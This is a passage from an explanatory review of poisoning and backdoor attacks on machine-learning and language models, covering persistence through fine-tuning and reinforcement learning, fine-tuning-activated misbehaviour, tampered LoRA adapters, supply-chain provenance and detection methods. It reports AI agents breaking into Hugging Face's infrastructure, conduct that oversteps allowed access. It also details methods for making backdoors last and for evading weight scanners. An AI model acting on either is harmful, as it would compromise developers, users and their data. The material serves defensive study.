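Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov proposed a defence that detects whether a model slants its text for any name on a list. The tester doesn't need access to the weights or prior knowledge of the slant, but the list must include the affected name. Their experiments covered text generation, summarising and translation, and came before researchers turned to bias in chat assistants.

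### Fairness attacks since 2021

Later studies mostly refined the attacks on classifiers. *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning* (2021) describes a single method for attacking accuracy and fairness together. *Adversarial Bias* (2025) again considers an attacker who wants to stay hidden, and who tries to widen the gap between groups while preserving overall performance. The attacker trains a substitute model, checks how it treats each group and uses the result to decide which people's records to copy into the next batch of poisoned data.

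Other researchers have moved to collaborative training, in which several organisations build one model without sharing their data. Each organisation trains on its own records and sends its weight changes to a central server, which combines them. A dishonest participant can tamper with the weights directly. *Fairis* (2026) describes EAB-FL, an earlier attack that finds weights with little effect on accuracy and puts the bias there. Another attack, by Kasyap and colleagues, increased the disparity between groups by as much as 90%, and an existing method for fair collaborative training failed to contain it. *Fairis* proposes a way of combining the contributions that limits each participant's influence. Its developers claim it is the first such rule designed to resist these attacks.

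### Testing by subgroup

The most direct control is to test the model separately on each group, using a reference set whose labels the attacker could not have changed. Jagielski and colleagues suggest a diverse, carefully annotated reference set as a possible way around their impossibility result, because it adds human knowledge that the training data lack. The bank in the earlier example could ask experienced staff to review a few hundred old applications and store their decisions where nobody who handles the training data can edit them. General data checks would not replace this test, because the 150 false refusals are correctly formatted and change the overall approval rate by only 7.5 points.

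The size of the reference set limits what the bank can detect. Approval rates in a small sample vary by chance, so a gap may appear where there is none, or a real one may disappear. If the true approval rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of people the bank needs from each group is about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The factor 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the gap and a 5% chance of a false alarm when no gap exists. For rates of 60% and 45%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.2475) / 0.0225, or about 170 people.

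| Approval rates | Gap | People needed from each group |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 45% | 15 points | 170 |
| 60% and 50% | 10 points | 385 |
| 60% and 55% | 5 points | 1,530 |
| 60% and 58% | 2 points | 9,490 |

Halving the gap between groups roughly quadruples the number of people needed to detect it, so a patient attacker can keep the gap too small for a small reference set to reveal. With 50 people from each group, even a 15-point gap would often look like chance.

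Trusted labels make the test more sensitive. The poisoned model refuses a quarter of the deserving applicants in the second group. If the reference set contains 20 such applicants, the chance that the model approves them all is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. The bank would almost certainly see at least one wrong refusal, but it would need more applicants in the set if its model normally made many mistakes.

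Testing more subgroups requires more reviewed applications. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 combinations, so at 170 people each the bank would need 6,800 reviewed applications. With a 5% false-alarm rate, it should expect about two false alarms per 40 tests. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but require still more people.

The bank also has to test the right subgroups. An attacker who uses clustering to choose a target may pick a group with no obvious label, such as renters with two jobs and a recent change of address. The bank could cluster its own reference set and test each cluster, but its clusters may not match the attacker's.

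## Backdoors that outlast or await fine-tuning in language models, 2023 to 2026

Experiments on large language models have found that an attacker needs a roughly fixed number of documents to plant a backdoor, whatever the size of the dataset, and that fine-tuning on clean data weakens most backdoors without reliably removing them. These findings contradict two earlier beliefs, which suggested that large models would be hard to tamper with. The first was that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, which becomes less practical as datasets grow, and the second was that clean fine-tuning removes tampering. Kurita and colleagues had already planted a backdoor in BERT that survived fine-tuning, but BERT is very small compared with the language models that developers now build on.

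### A fixed number of documents

An outsider can try to poison pre-training text by publishing on the public web. Developers measure this text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter (another name for a weight), so a model with 13 billion parameters needs 260 billion tokens. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) assumed that the attacker controls 0.1% of the data. For this model, that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

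Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attacker needs more poisoned documents as the training dataset grows. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. They wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise, and chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pre-training. They trained 72 models, three for each set-up, and gave some of the smaller ones half or double the usual amount of text.

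The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. They counted a rise of 50 as a noticeable decline into gibberish, and the trigger caused a rise of more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack.

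A likely reason is that a rare trigger appears only in the poisoned documents, so clean text hardly affects what the model learns about it. In the simplified spam filter, by contrast, the attacker's share of the data mattered because false and honest reports pulled the same threshold in opposite directions. A trigger in effect creates a subgroup with no genuine members, and Jagielski and colleagues similarly found that the amount of poison needed to attack a subgroup depended on the subgroup's size.

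Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) had needed as few as 100 poisoned examples to make a model treat chosen words as negative. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to answer harmful requests only when they contained a trigger. They then fitted a formula to the results, in which *n* is the number of training examples and *β* the number of poisoned ones:

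attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*β*)

For 20 poisoned examples, the formula gives 61% if the dataset has 1,000 examples and 49% if it has 100,000. For 50 poisoned examples, it gives about 86% in both cases. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same results, but dataset size also had little effect in a different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. When they used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make it switch to German after a trigger, 50 to 90 poisoned examples produced a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000 or 100,000 examples.

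### What further clean training did

The researchers did not continue training the models that wrote gibberish, so they tested further clean training on other models. One was Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, which they had taught to switch from English to German after a trigger. Every version of the backdoor started with a success rate near 100%, and at least 1,700 steps of clean pre-training slowly weakened it. How quickly it weakened depended on how they had spread the poisoned examples through the data. In Llama, a backdoor learned at the start of fine-tuning almost disappeared after 100,000 clean examples.

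They also imitated safety training by teaching the models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples reduced the success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and similar training reduced it almost to zero in Pythia. This test favours the defender because the examples directly opposed the planted behaviour. Real safety training also directly opposes a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, but a developer is less likely to have examples that oppose a more unusual behaviour.

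Souly and colleagues point out that earlier studies had mixed results. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* found that backdoors that produced gibberish survived later training, while those that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not. *Sleeper Agents* (2024) found that backdoors in Anthropic's Claude models survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models, but the researchers had planted these backdoors by fine-tuning rather than during pre-training.

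### Coding agents after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers often turn another company's model into an agent, a system that uses tools to carry out tasks. They may first fine-tune it on examples of successful work and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned high rewards. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) followed a backdoor through both stages in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*.

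The researchers used three open coding models from the Qwen family, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. The trigger was a short code comment. When an agent read it, the backdoor made the agent issue a command that uploaded a file of passwords and keys to the attacker. The imagined developer, unaware of the backdoor, fine-tuned each model for 3,000 steps on 5,000 successful coding sessions, then ran 150 steps of reinforcement learning. The model received a full reward for fixing a software bug and a partial reward for getting close to the correct fix.

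Fine-tuning cut the attack success rate from 100% to 8% on the 3B model, 20% on the 7B model and 7% on the 30B model. Reinforcement learning changed each rate by at most one percentage point. In a second test, which put the trigger as early as possible in the session, reinforcement learning raised the rate on the 30B model from 6% to 12%. Each test used 100 inputs, so this rise could be due to chance. Zhan and colleagues report that *Malice in Agentland* (2025) likewise found that reinforcement learning improved agents' work and left their backdoors essentially unchanged.

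It is unclear why the backdoor survived reinforcement learning. The clean tasks contained no trigger, so the agent never lost a reward for issuing the malicious command. The developer's settings may also have helped the backdoor survive. The learning rate was at most a hundredth of the rate used in fine-tuning, and training ran for far fewer steps, so the weights probably changed much less.

Further fine-tuning greatly reduced the attack's success rate only when the data changed. On the 7B model, another 3,100 steps on the same sessions reduced it from 20% to 17%. When the researchers switched to 4,871 new sessions, a further 3,100 steps reduced it from 17% to 2%. But the new sessions were failed attempts at coding tasks, whereas the original ones were successful, so novelty alone may not explain the difference. Training on failures could also make the agent worse at its tasks.

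### Why some backdoors survive clean training

Zhan and colleagues explain survival with the same approximation that Kurita and colleagues used to design their attack in 2020. It considers a single step of clean fine-tuning. Let *L*ᵦ be the backdoor loss, which is low when the model reliably issues the attacker's command after the trigger, and let *G*ᵦ be its gradient. Let *G*꜀ be the gradient of the ordinary loss on clean data. If the weights change by a small amount Δ, the backdoor loss changes by approximately *G*ᵦ · Δ. A clean training step with learning rate *η* changes the weights by −*ηG*꜀. Putting this in place of Δ gives

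change in *L*ᵦ ≈ −*η* (*G*ᵦ · *G*꜀)

If a model had only two weights, with *G*ᵦ at (2, −1) and *G*꜀ at (1, 4), the product would be 2 × 1 + (−1) × 4 = −2, and the step would weaken the backdoor. With *G*꜀ at (1, 1), the product would be +1, and the developer's own training would strengthen it.

The loss after the step therefore depends on its value beforehand and on the product of the gradients. Zhan and colleagues call the corresponding properties of a backdoor its strength and its compatibility. Strength is higher when the initial backdoor loss is lower. Compatibility measures how far the clean gradient points along the backdoor gradient:

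*C* = (*G*ᵦ · *G*꜀) / ‖*G*ᵦ‖

The researchers made many variants of one backdoored model to test each property. Among variants with compatibility close to zero, the success rate after fine-tuning ranged from 23% for the weakest to as much as 95% for the strongest. Among variants of similar strength, those with higher compatibility generally survived better. The ordinary backdoors had negative compatibility on all three models, which fits the sharp drop during fine-tuning. The formula describes only one small step, while both gradients change over 3,000 steps. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning.

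### Refining a backdoor so that it lasts

An attacker can use this account to improve a backdoor before releasing the model. Zhan and colleagues' method, PersistBD, trains a backdoored model further to strengthen the backdoor, make it more compatible with clean training and preserve the model's normal behaviour.

Training for compatibility directly would take a lot of computation, because it requires the gradient of a gradient. The method instead shifts the weights a short distance *ε* in the direction that strengthens the backdoor, and trains the model to do well on clean data at that shifted position. The clean loss there is approximately the original clean loss minus *εC*, so lowering it tends to raise the compatibility *C*. The attacker didn't have the developer's data and used coding sessions from other tasks instead.

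| Model | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | Ordinary, after reinforcement learning | Refined backdoor, after fine-tuning | Refined, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7B | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30B | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Compatibility rose from negative to positive on all three models, but it barely became positive on the 3B model, which also had the smallest gain in survival.

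A careful developer might still have noticed something wrong. Before any clean training, the refined 7B model issued the malicious command on 5% of inputs that had no trigger. Planting the original backdoor also reduced the number of test problems the 30B model solved from 101 of 300 to 20, and it did not recover during the developer's training. The untampered 3B and 7B models had solved none of the problems, so this test could not reveal similar damage to them.

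An earlier method, P-Trojan, chooses a trigger that makes the backdoor more compatible with a normal task. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) searched for triggers of 3 to 15 tokens whose backdoor gradient pointed in nearly the same direction as the gradient of a normal task, in this case classifying film reviews. They measured the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In one comparison, an ordinary trigger of rare words had a similarity of 0.20, and its success rate fell from 100% to 70% after fine-tuning on clean reviews. The P-Trojan trigger had a similarity of 0.60 and still worked every time.

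Cui and colleagues then fine-tuned their models, which had between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming. The attack still worked 99% to 100% of the time. But the training data also included clean film reviews, a common way to stop a model from forgetting an earlier task, and the researchers had matched the trigger to that task. When they left the reviews out, the attack's success rate on the 1.5B model was 67%, and the model's accuracy on reviews was 81% instead of 88%. Training on data from an earlier task to preserve a skill may therefore also preserve a backdoor tied to that task.

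Zhan and colleagues adapted P-Trojan to their 7B coding agent. After fine-tuning, it succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 40% for an ordinary backdoor and 80% for PersistBD. Combining P-Trojan with PersistBD gave 100%. These tests used an earlier data split, in which some of the attacker's examples also appeared in the developer's training set, so the rates aren't comparable with those in the table.

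### Models that turn bad when a user fine-tunes them

All these backdoors already work when the attacker releases the model, so someone who happened to test the right input could find them. In *Watch Your Steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) made models that behave well until a user fine-tunes them on harmless data. The models then misbehave on ordinary inputs, without any trigger. The method is called FAB ("finetuning-activated adversarial behaviors").

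The attacker simulates the user's fine-tuning while training the model. At each training step, the attacker copies the current model and fine-tunes the copy for 50 steps on Alpaca, a public collection of general instructions and answers. The attacker then calculates how the copy's weights would have to change to produce more of the bad behaviour, and applies that change to the original. An exact calculation would trace the effect of each original weight through all 50 steps. FAB avoids this by assuming that a change to the original passes to the copy unaltered.

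In full, the attacker minimises

*λ*₁ *D*(*θ*, *θ*ᵣ) + *λ*₂ *A*(FT(*θ*)) + *λ*₃ *A*(*θ* + noise)

*D* measures how much the model's output differs from that of a well-behaved reference model with weights *θ*ᵣ, so the first term keeps the bad behaviour hidden. *A* is the attacker's loss, and FT(*θ*) is the model after the simulated fine-tuning. The last term adds random noise to the weights, because the user's fine-tuning will differ from the simulation.

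Gloaguen and colleagues planted three behaviours: mentioning a fast-food brand in answers to unrelated questions, answering harmful requests, and refusing harmless requests with flimsy excuses. The table shows how often each behaviour appeared before and after users fine-tuned the models on four kinds of data.

| Behaviour and model | Before | General instructions | Programming | Mathematics | Medical questions |
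|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising, Llama 1B | 0.3% | 0.1% | 11.3% | 27.5% | 48.3% |
| Advertising, Phi-2 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 47.2% | 65.3% | 43.8% |
| Answering harmful requests, Llama 3B | 3.1% | 55.5% | 89.9% | 94.7% | 92.1% |
| The same, untampered Llama 3B | 4.4% | 11.0% | 42.7% | 24.2% | 22.5% |
| Refusing harmless requests, Llama 1B | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 25.2% | Not tested |

Fine-tuning also weakens the safeguards of untampered models, but the tampered models lost far more of theirs. Advertising didn't appear after fine-tuning on general instructions, probably because that data taught the model to answer similar questions without it. Refusal was the hardest behaviour to activate, since most fine-tuning data trains models to answer.

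FAB does not appear robust to the user's choices in the paper's own tests, although the paper describes it that way. In the advertising test on Llama 1B with medical data, the average success rate was 43.6% with the standard settings. It fell to 8.8% when the user trained a LoRA adapter, and to below 5% with each of three other learning rates. The attack still matters because the standard settings were close to the defaults of a popular training library, and an attacker who offers a free model to thousands of people needs the attack to work on only some of them. The behaviour appeared within a few hundred steps, so a user who tests the model again after fine-tuning has a good chance of noticing it, but the safety scores published with the original model would not reveal it.

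### Tampered LoRA adapters

A LoRA adapter adds a correction to a large model's weights without changing the weights themselves. Each correction is the product of two narrow matrices, whose width is called the rank. A 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, but a rank-16 correction to it needs only about 131,000. This makes adapters cheap to train and easy to share. Users often attach a downloaded adapter and use the model straight away, so a backdoor in the adapter may never have to survive further training.

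Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, measured how few poisoned examples it takes to plant a backdoor in a LoRA adapter. The adapters were for a security filter, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters that classifies users' messages as prompt injections or harmless. Lelle added poisoned examples to 546 clean ones. Each poisoned example was a prompt injection preceded by a citation of an internet standard and labeled "harmless". An attacker who knew the trigger could then get any prompt injection past the filter.

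The attack succeeded 2% of the time with 10 poisoned examples, 31% with 15, 73% with 20 and 100% with 25. The filter's accuracy on messages without the trigger stayed at about 96%, the same as without any poison. A 7B model was easier to corrupt. Five poisoned examples gave a 58% success rate on it, but had no effect on the smaller model. With 25 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded 53% of the time on adapters of rank 8 and 100% of the time on those of ranks 16 and 32.

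The backdoor also responded to text other than the exact trigger. Citations of other documents in the same series of internet standards activated it 96% of the time on average, but similar citations of other organisations' standards did so only 17% of the time. In a small Llama model, the same poisoning linked the backdoor to a common word at the start of the citation. The attacker may therefore not know exactly which text activates the backdoor.

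Lelle's attacker trains the adapter, but Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) showed in *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* how to corrupt one that somebody else has published, without its training data. The attacker generates questions suited to the adapter's task, records its answers, and uses both to train a second, heavily poisoned adapter. The attacker then merges the two, keeping the parts of the clean adapter that matter most for normal work, and can publish the result as an ordinary copy of a useful adapter. In four of the six adapters tested, the backdoor activated without its trigger 50% to 70% less often than with earlier methods.

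### How much applies to frontier models

The models in these experiments are much smaller than the most capable commercial systems, and the results show no simple effect of size. The same 250 documents worked on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and Lelle needed fewer poisoned examples for a larger model. *Sleeper Agents* found that backdoors lasted better in larger models, but in the coding study the ordinary backdoor survived less well in the 30B model than in the 7B one. These results don't justify assuming that size protects a model, or that 250 documents would be enough for a model a hundred times larger.

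Frontier developers also put their models through far more training after pre-training than these researchers did. An outsider who poisons web pages would need the backdoor to survive all of it, and Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't demonstrate a complete attack of this kind. The behaviours they tested were simple. A more complicated one, such as making an agent take a series of harmful actions in a particular situation, might need more poisoned documents.

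An attacker who supplies the model has an easier task, and commercial developers do build on other companies' models. Zhan and colleagues give the example of Composer 2, Cursor's coding model, which is based on the open model Kimi K2.5. Cursor continued pre-training that model, fine-tuned it briefly and then applied large-scale reinforcement learning. The coding study covers a similar sequence with much less training. It shows that a backdoor can survive these kinds of training, but not how much of it would remain in a product like Composer 2.

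Another limit is that researchers choose a trigger and test the model on inputs that contain it, so a success rate of 74% does not measure how often the trigger would occur in real use. For a coding agent, the attacker could put the trigger in a public repository and wait for the agent to read the file. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) used the length of the input as the trigger, which a filter that searches for suspicious words would not detect. This took as few as 90 poisoned examples. A conversation can become long enough to activate the backdoor without any action by the attacker, although the researchers present this as a proof of concept.

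## Checking where models and data come from, 2023 to 2026

Fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove a backdoor, so a developer would do better to keep tampered models and data out, which requires knowing where they came from. In several cases since 2023, the weak point was the address or account name that people used to find a file.

### Addresses and names that change hands

A large image dataset is often a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. The picture at an address may have changed since the curators made the list. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out that some of the addresses belong to expired domains, which anyone can buy and use to replace the original pictures. They calculated that $60 would have been enough in 2022 to poison 0.01% of either of two public datasets,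 LAION-400M (about 40,000 pictures) or COYO-700M.

Carlini and colleagues also described an attack on datasets made by copying a website at predictable times, such as the regular snapshots of Wikipedia. The attacker edits a page just before it is copied. A volunteer may undo the edit within minutes, but it stays in the snapshot. They estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents this way if nothing else stopped the edits.

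Names can mislead people too. For *PoisonGPT* (2023), the company Mithril Security altered GPT-J-6B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon. The company changed the weights behind that one fact and left the rest of the model's behaviour much as it was, and accuracy on a standard test differed from the original's by only 0.1%. Mithril then uploaded the model to Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models and datasets, from an account called "EleuterAI", which is missing the "h".

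*Organization Confusion on Hugging Face*, a case in the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes a researcher who registered an account in the name of a real company. Employees found the account, mistook it for the official one and joined.

In 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed in *Model Namespace Reuse* that a stranger could take over an abandoned account name on Hugging Face. Programs fetch a model by its account name and model name. If the owner deletes the account, someone else can register the account name and upload a different model under the old model name. Programs that still use the old address may then fetch the replacement. Unit 42 used this method to run its own model on Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. A developer can avoid the problem by requesting one exact version of a model, identified by its hash, instead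 of whatever model is currently at the address.

### What Hugging Face found after the July 2026 breach

An intruder inside a hub could alter models without using a misleading name. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack began with a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the company's dataset-processing software to run code on one of its machines. The agents then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend.

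In that first account, dated July 16, Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the site). It also checked its published software packages and container images (ready-to-run bundles of software) and found them clean. It was still assessing whether the intruders had reached customers' data.

Hugging Face published a longer technical account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a passage identifying the accessed customer content as five datasets, all apparently connected with security challenges and their solutions. No other customer-facing models, datasets or Spaces were affected.

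Dubach adds in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the company found no unauthorised change to its code and no database writes from the machines it examined. He points out that these findings don't show that the intruders lacked write access. The findings are also the company's own, so a user who wants to check a particular model independently needs something an intruder at the hub could not have changed. A hash displayed beside the model isn't enough, because someone who can replace the model may also be able to replace the hash.

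### Hashing a dataset

Cryptographic hashes such as SHA-256 can protect a dataset as well as a model, because nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash. To protect a list of web pictures, the curator downloads each picture, computes its hash and publishes the hash beside its address. Anyone who later downloads the picture computes the hash again and discards the picture if the hashes differ.

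This check stops an attacker who buys an expired domain from tampering with the data, but it also rejects files with harmless changes. If a website shrinks its pictures to save space, they will all fail the check, so the dataset gets smaller each year. Developers who accept mismatches to keep more data make the attack possible again.

A hash also doesn't help if the data was already bad when the curator hashed it. The Wikipedia attack works because the malicious edit is already in the snapshot. To counter this attack, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying pages in a random order, so that an attacker can't predict when to edit, or giving volunteers time to undo bad edits before a snapshot becomes final.

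Someone must also act when a check finds a mismatch. The comments on the mismatched model that Gu and colleagues found in 2017 suggest that users may not.

### Signing a model

A digital signature connects a hash to a signer. Only the signer's private key, which stays secret, can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with the signer's public key. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of Model Signing, a free tool for signing models.

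A large model may consist of dozens of files, so the tool computes a hash for each one and lists the hashes in a manifest. It signs the manifest and saves the signature in a separate file that accompanies the model. The person who downloads the model recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature. Changing, adding or removing a file makes the check fail, unless the user has told the tool to ignore that file.

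Long-lived private keys take effort to protect, so the tool can also use Sigstore, a free signing service. The signer logs in with an existing account, such as a work email address. Sigstore issues a certificate that links this identity to a temporary key, and records the signature in a public log. The user must then state which identity they expect, because anyone can produce a valid signature under their own identity, as "EleuterAI" could have done for its altered model.

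A valid signature therefore proves that the files have not changed since whoever controlled a particular key or account signed them. It does not show how the signer trained the model. The table shows how hashes and signatures apply to the cases above and to a dishonest supplier.

| What went wrong | Would a hash saved earlier catch it? | Would checking for the right signer catch it? |
|---|---|---|
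| A new owner of an expired domain swaps a picture | Yes | Yes, if the curator signed the list of hashes |
| A misspelt account offers an altered model | No, because the user has no earlier hash | Yes, if the user knows the real publisher's identity |
| A stranger takes over a deleted account | Yes | Yes, unless the stranger also has the old signing key |
| An intruder alters a model on the hub | Yes | Yes, unless the hub holds the signing key |
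| The supplier trains a backdoor into the model | No | No |

Signing works the same way for other files whose later changes could be dangerous, including the tool descriptions that connected assistants read.

### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists a program's components so that its owner can quickly check whether a newly discovered flaw affects it. Two common formats now cover AI. CycloneDX, an OWASP project, added support for machine-learning models in 2023. SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, added profiles for AI models and datasets with version 3.0 in 2024.

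For the bank's assistant, such a document might name the pre-trained model and its version, the adapter, the fine-tuning dataset, the hash of each and the supplier. SPDX can also record that one component was "trained on" another. If someone discovers a backdoor in the pre-trained model, the bank can search its bills of materials and find every system built on that model. Without them, it would have to ask each team whether it used the model, and some teams might not know.

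The accuracy of a bill of materials depends on the supplier. Signing the document shows who made the claims in it, which may help in a dispute, but a supplier that has poisoned a dataset is unlikely to disclose it. Suppliers may also lack the information needed to complete the document. For example, nobody can fully reconstruct the history of a model merged from three anonymous adapters.

### Government guidance and adoption

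In May 2025, the US agencies CISA, NSA and FBI, with partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, published *AI Data Security*. This nonbinding guidance covers risks from the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and drift, the gradual change in real data that makes a model out of date. It also covers the expired-domain attack and the snapshot attack. The agencies recommend recording where data came from in a signed log that allows additions but no deletions, checking hashes when data is stored or moved, and signing each trusted revision of a dataset. They also recommend encryption, access controls and regular risk assessments.

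NVIDIA has signed the models it publishes in its catalogue since March 2025. Individual contributors are harder to reach and often give little information about their data. Chen and colleagues surveyed LoRA adapters and found that about 89% either came without their training data or used public datasets directly. Because the figure combines the two groups, it doesn't show how many adapters lacked any record of their data. It does suggest that a buyer will often have only the weights to examine.

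### Reading the changes in the weights

Since 2025, researchers have developed several ways to look for a backdoor without knowing its trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that works without running the suspect model. It subtracts the trusted base model's weights from the suspect model's, which leaves only what fine-tuning changed. It then measures how strongly the changes in the early layers act on each token in the vocabulary. If fine-tuning taught the model to detect a particular word, the changes should act unusually strongly on that word.

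The raw scores are nearly useless, because any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to amplify the same tokens. Two unrelated clean models ranked the tokens so similarly that the correlation was 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score *s* with its average *μ* and standard deviation *σ* in a few clean models fine-tuned from the same base:

*z* = (*s* − *μ*) / *σ*

Suppose one token scores 9 in the suspect model and averages 8 in clean models with a standard deviation of 2, so its *z* is 0.5. Another token scores 4 and averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so its *z* is 6. The second token ranks higher despite its lower raw score.

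Khilar fixed the scanning procedure before building the test backdoors, which guards against tuning it to fit them. The scan ranked a word or word fragment from the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors, in two small models with vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens. The scan still succeeded in 12 of 14 cases when the attacker left the early layers unchanged to evade it.

An attacker who knew the method could defeat it easily. Khilar added the detection score to the attacker's training loss as a penalty, which kept the score low. The method then found none of the triggers, while the backdoor still worked every time and normal accuracy did not change. The weights the method examines aren't the ones that make the backdoor work. Restoring all of them to their original values left the attack success rate at 97%, so an owner who finds a trigger this way still needs another method to remove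 the backdoor.

Methods that detect backdoors by running the model have had mixed results. Khilar cites one that detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms. In an earlier public competition, methods that searched for triggers by following gradients recovered about 16% of them, roughly the same as random sentences would have.

### Scanning adapters

A hub with thousands of adapters needs a fast way to check them. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) reduces each adapter to 20 numbers by calculating five statistics for the adapter's changes to each of four matrices in one layer. Several of these statistics describe the singular values, which measure how strongly a change acts in each of its independent directions. The largest value makes up 40% of the total if the values are 4, 3 and 3, but 80% if they are 8, 1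 and 1. A backdoor often connects one trigger to one response, and the researchers found that backdoored adapters tended to concentrate their changes in one direction, as in the second example.

A simple classifier was trained on 400 clean adapters and 100 poisoned ones for each of three language models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. It then correctly classified all 50 new clean adapters and all 50 new poisoned ones for each model.

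The result is not decisive, because the poisoned test adapters used the same two kinds of trigger as the training ones, and the researchers assumed an attacker who does not try to evade the scanner. The test was also small for a tool meant to scan a whole hub. If the true false-alarm rate were 5%, a test of 50 clean adapters would still produce no false alarms about 8% of the time, but a scan of 3,000 clean adapters would wrongly flag about 150. The approach may also work less well on larger models. Khilar cites a test in which a similar approach separated clean and poisoned adapters perfectly for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but did only a little better than guessing for one with 7 billion.

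Chen and colleagues had already tested PEFTGuard, an earlier scanner that also reads only the weights, on poisoned adapters they made by merging a clean adapter with a poisoned one. It passed every adapter, clean or poisoned. They also tried LLMScan, which monitors the model's internal computation as it runs.

| Adapter's purpose | Poisoned adapters caught by PEFTGuard | Poisoned adapters caught by LLMScan |
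|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0% | 72% |
| General instructions | 0% | 22% |
| Hiding personal information | 0% | 89% |
| Medical questions | 0% | 25% |

LLMScan did much worse on the general and medical adapters, where the trigger was a topic instead of a fixed sentence. Chen and colleagues did not test the 20-number scanner, which appeared later. It might catch some of these adapters, but its perfect score came from tests against attackers who weren't trying to avoid detection.

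### Comparing a model's activations with a reference

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) compares the activations of a suspect model, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, with those of a reference model. To make the reference model, the tester fine-tunes a public model believed to be clean on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match the suspect model's. Those prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the reference model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The tester then gives both models a larger set of prompts and looks for those on which their activations differ most.

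The tester doesn't have to guess the exact trigger, because related prompts also produce a difference. In one test model, prompts showing obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter activated a backdoor. Milder prompts about the books didn't activate it but still produced a noticeable difference.

The researchers used 518 groups of ten prompts and scored how close to the top of the ranking the relevant groups came, with 1 being a perfect ranking. The table gives the scores for one of their two measures of the difference in activations.

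| Backdoor responds to | Random ranking | Their method |
|---|---|---|
| Obsessive Harry Potter enthusiasm | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| A user in emotional distress | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| A policy question from someone claiming to work for the government | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| A fixed marker that imitates deployment | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| A memorised suffix that unlocks harmful answers | 0.31 | 0.85 |

These are ranking scores, not the share of backdoors detected. A person still has to study the top prompts and work out what they have in common. The results also depend on the prompt set. Another language model wrote it without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers asked for a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. A tester's own collection might not include any prompts close to an unusual trigger.

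Haselhorst and colleagues also trained a model to keep its activations close to the public model's. They report that this training could not hide the backdoor without weakening it. This result is more encouraging than Khilar's, but the team tested only one natural way of evading the method, and an attacker may find a better one.

### Removing triggers nobody has found

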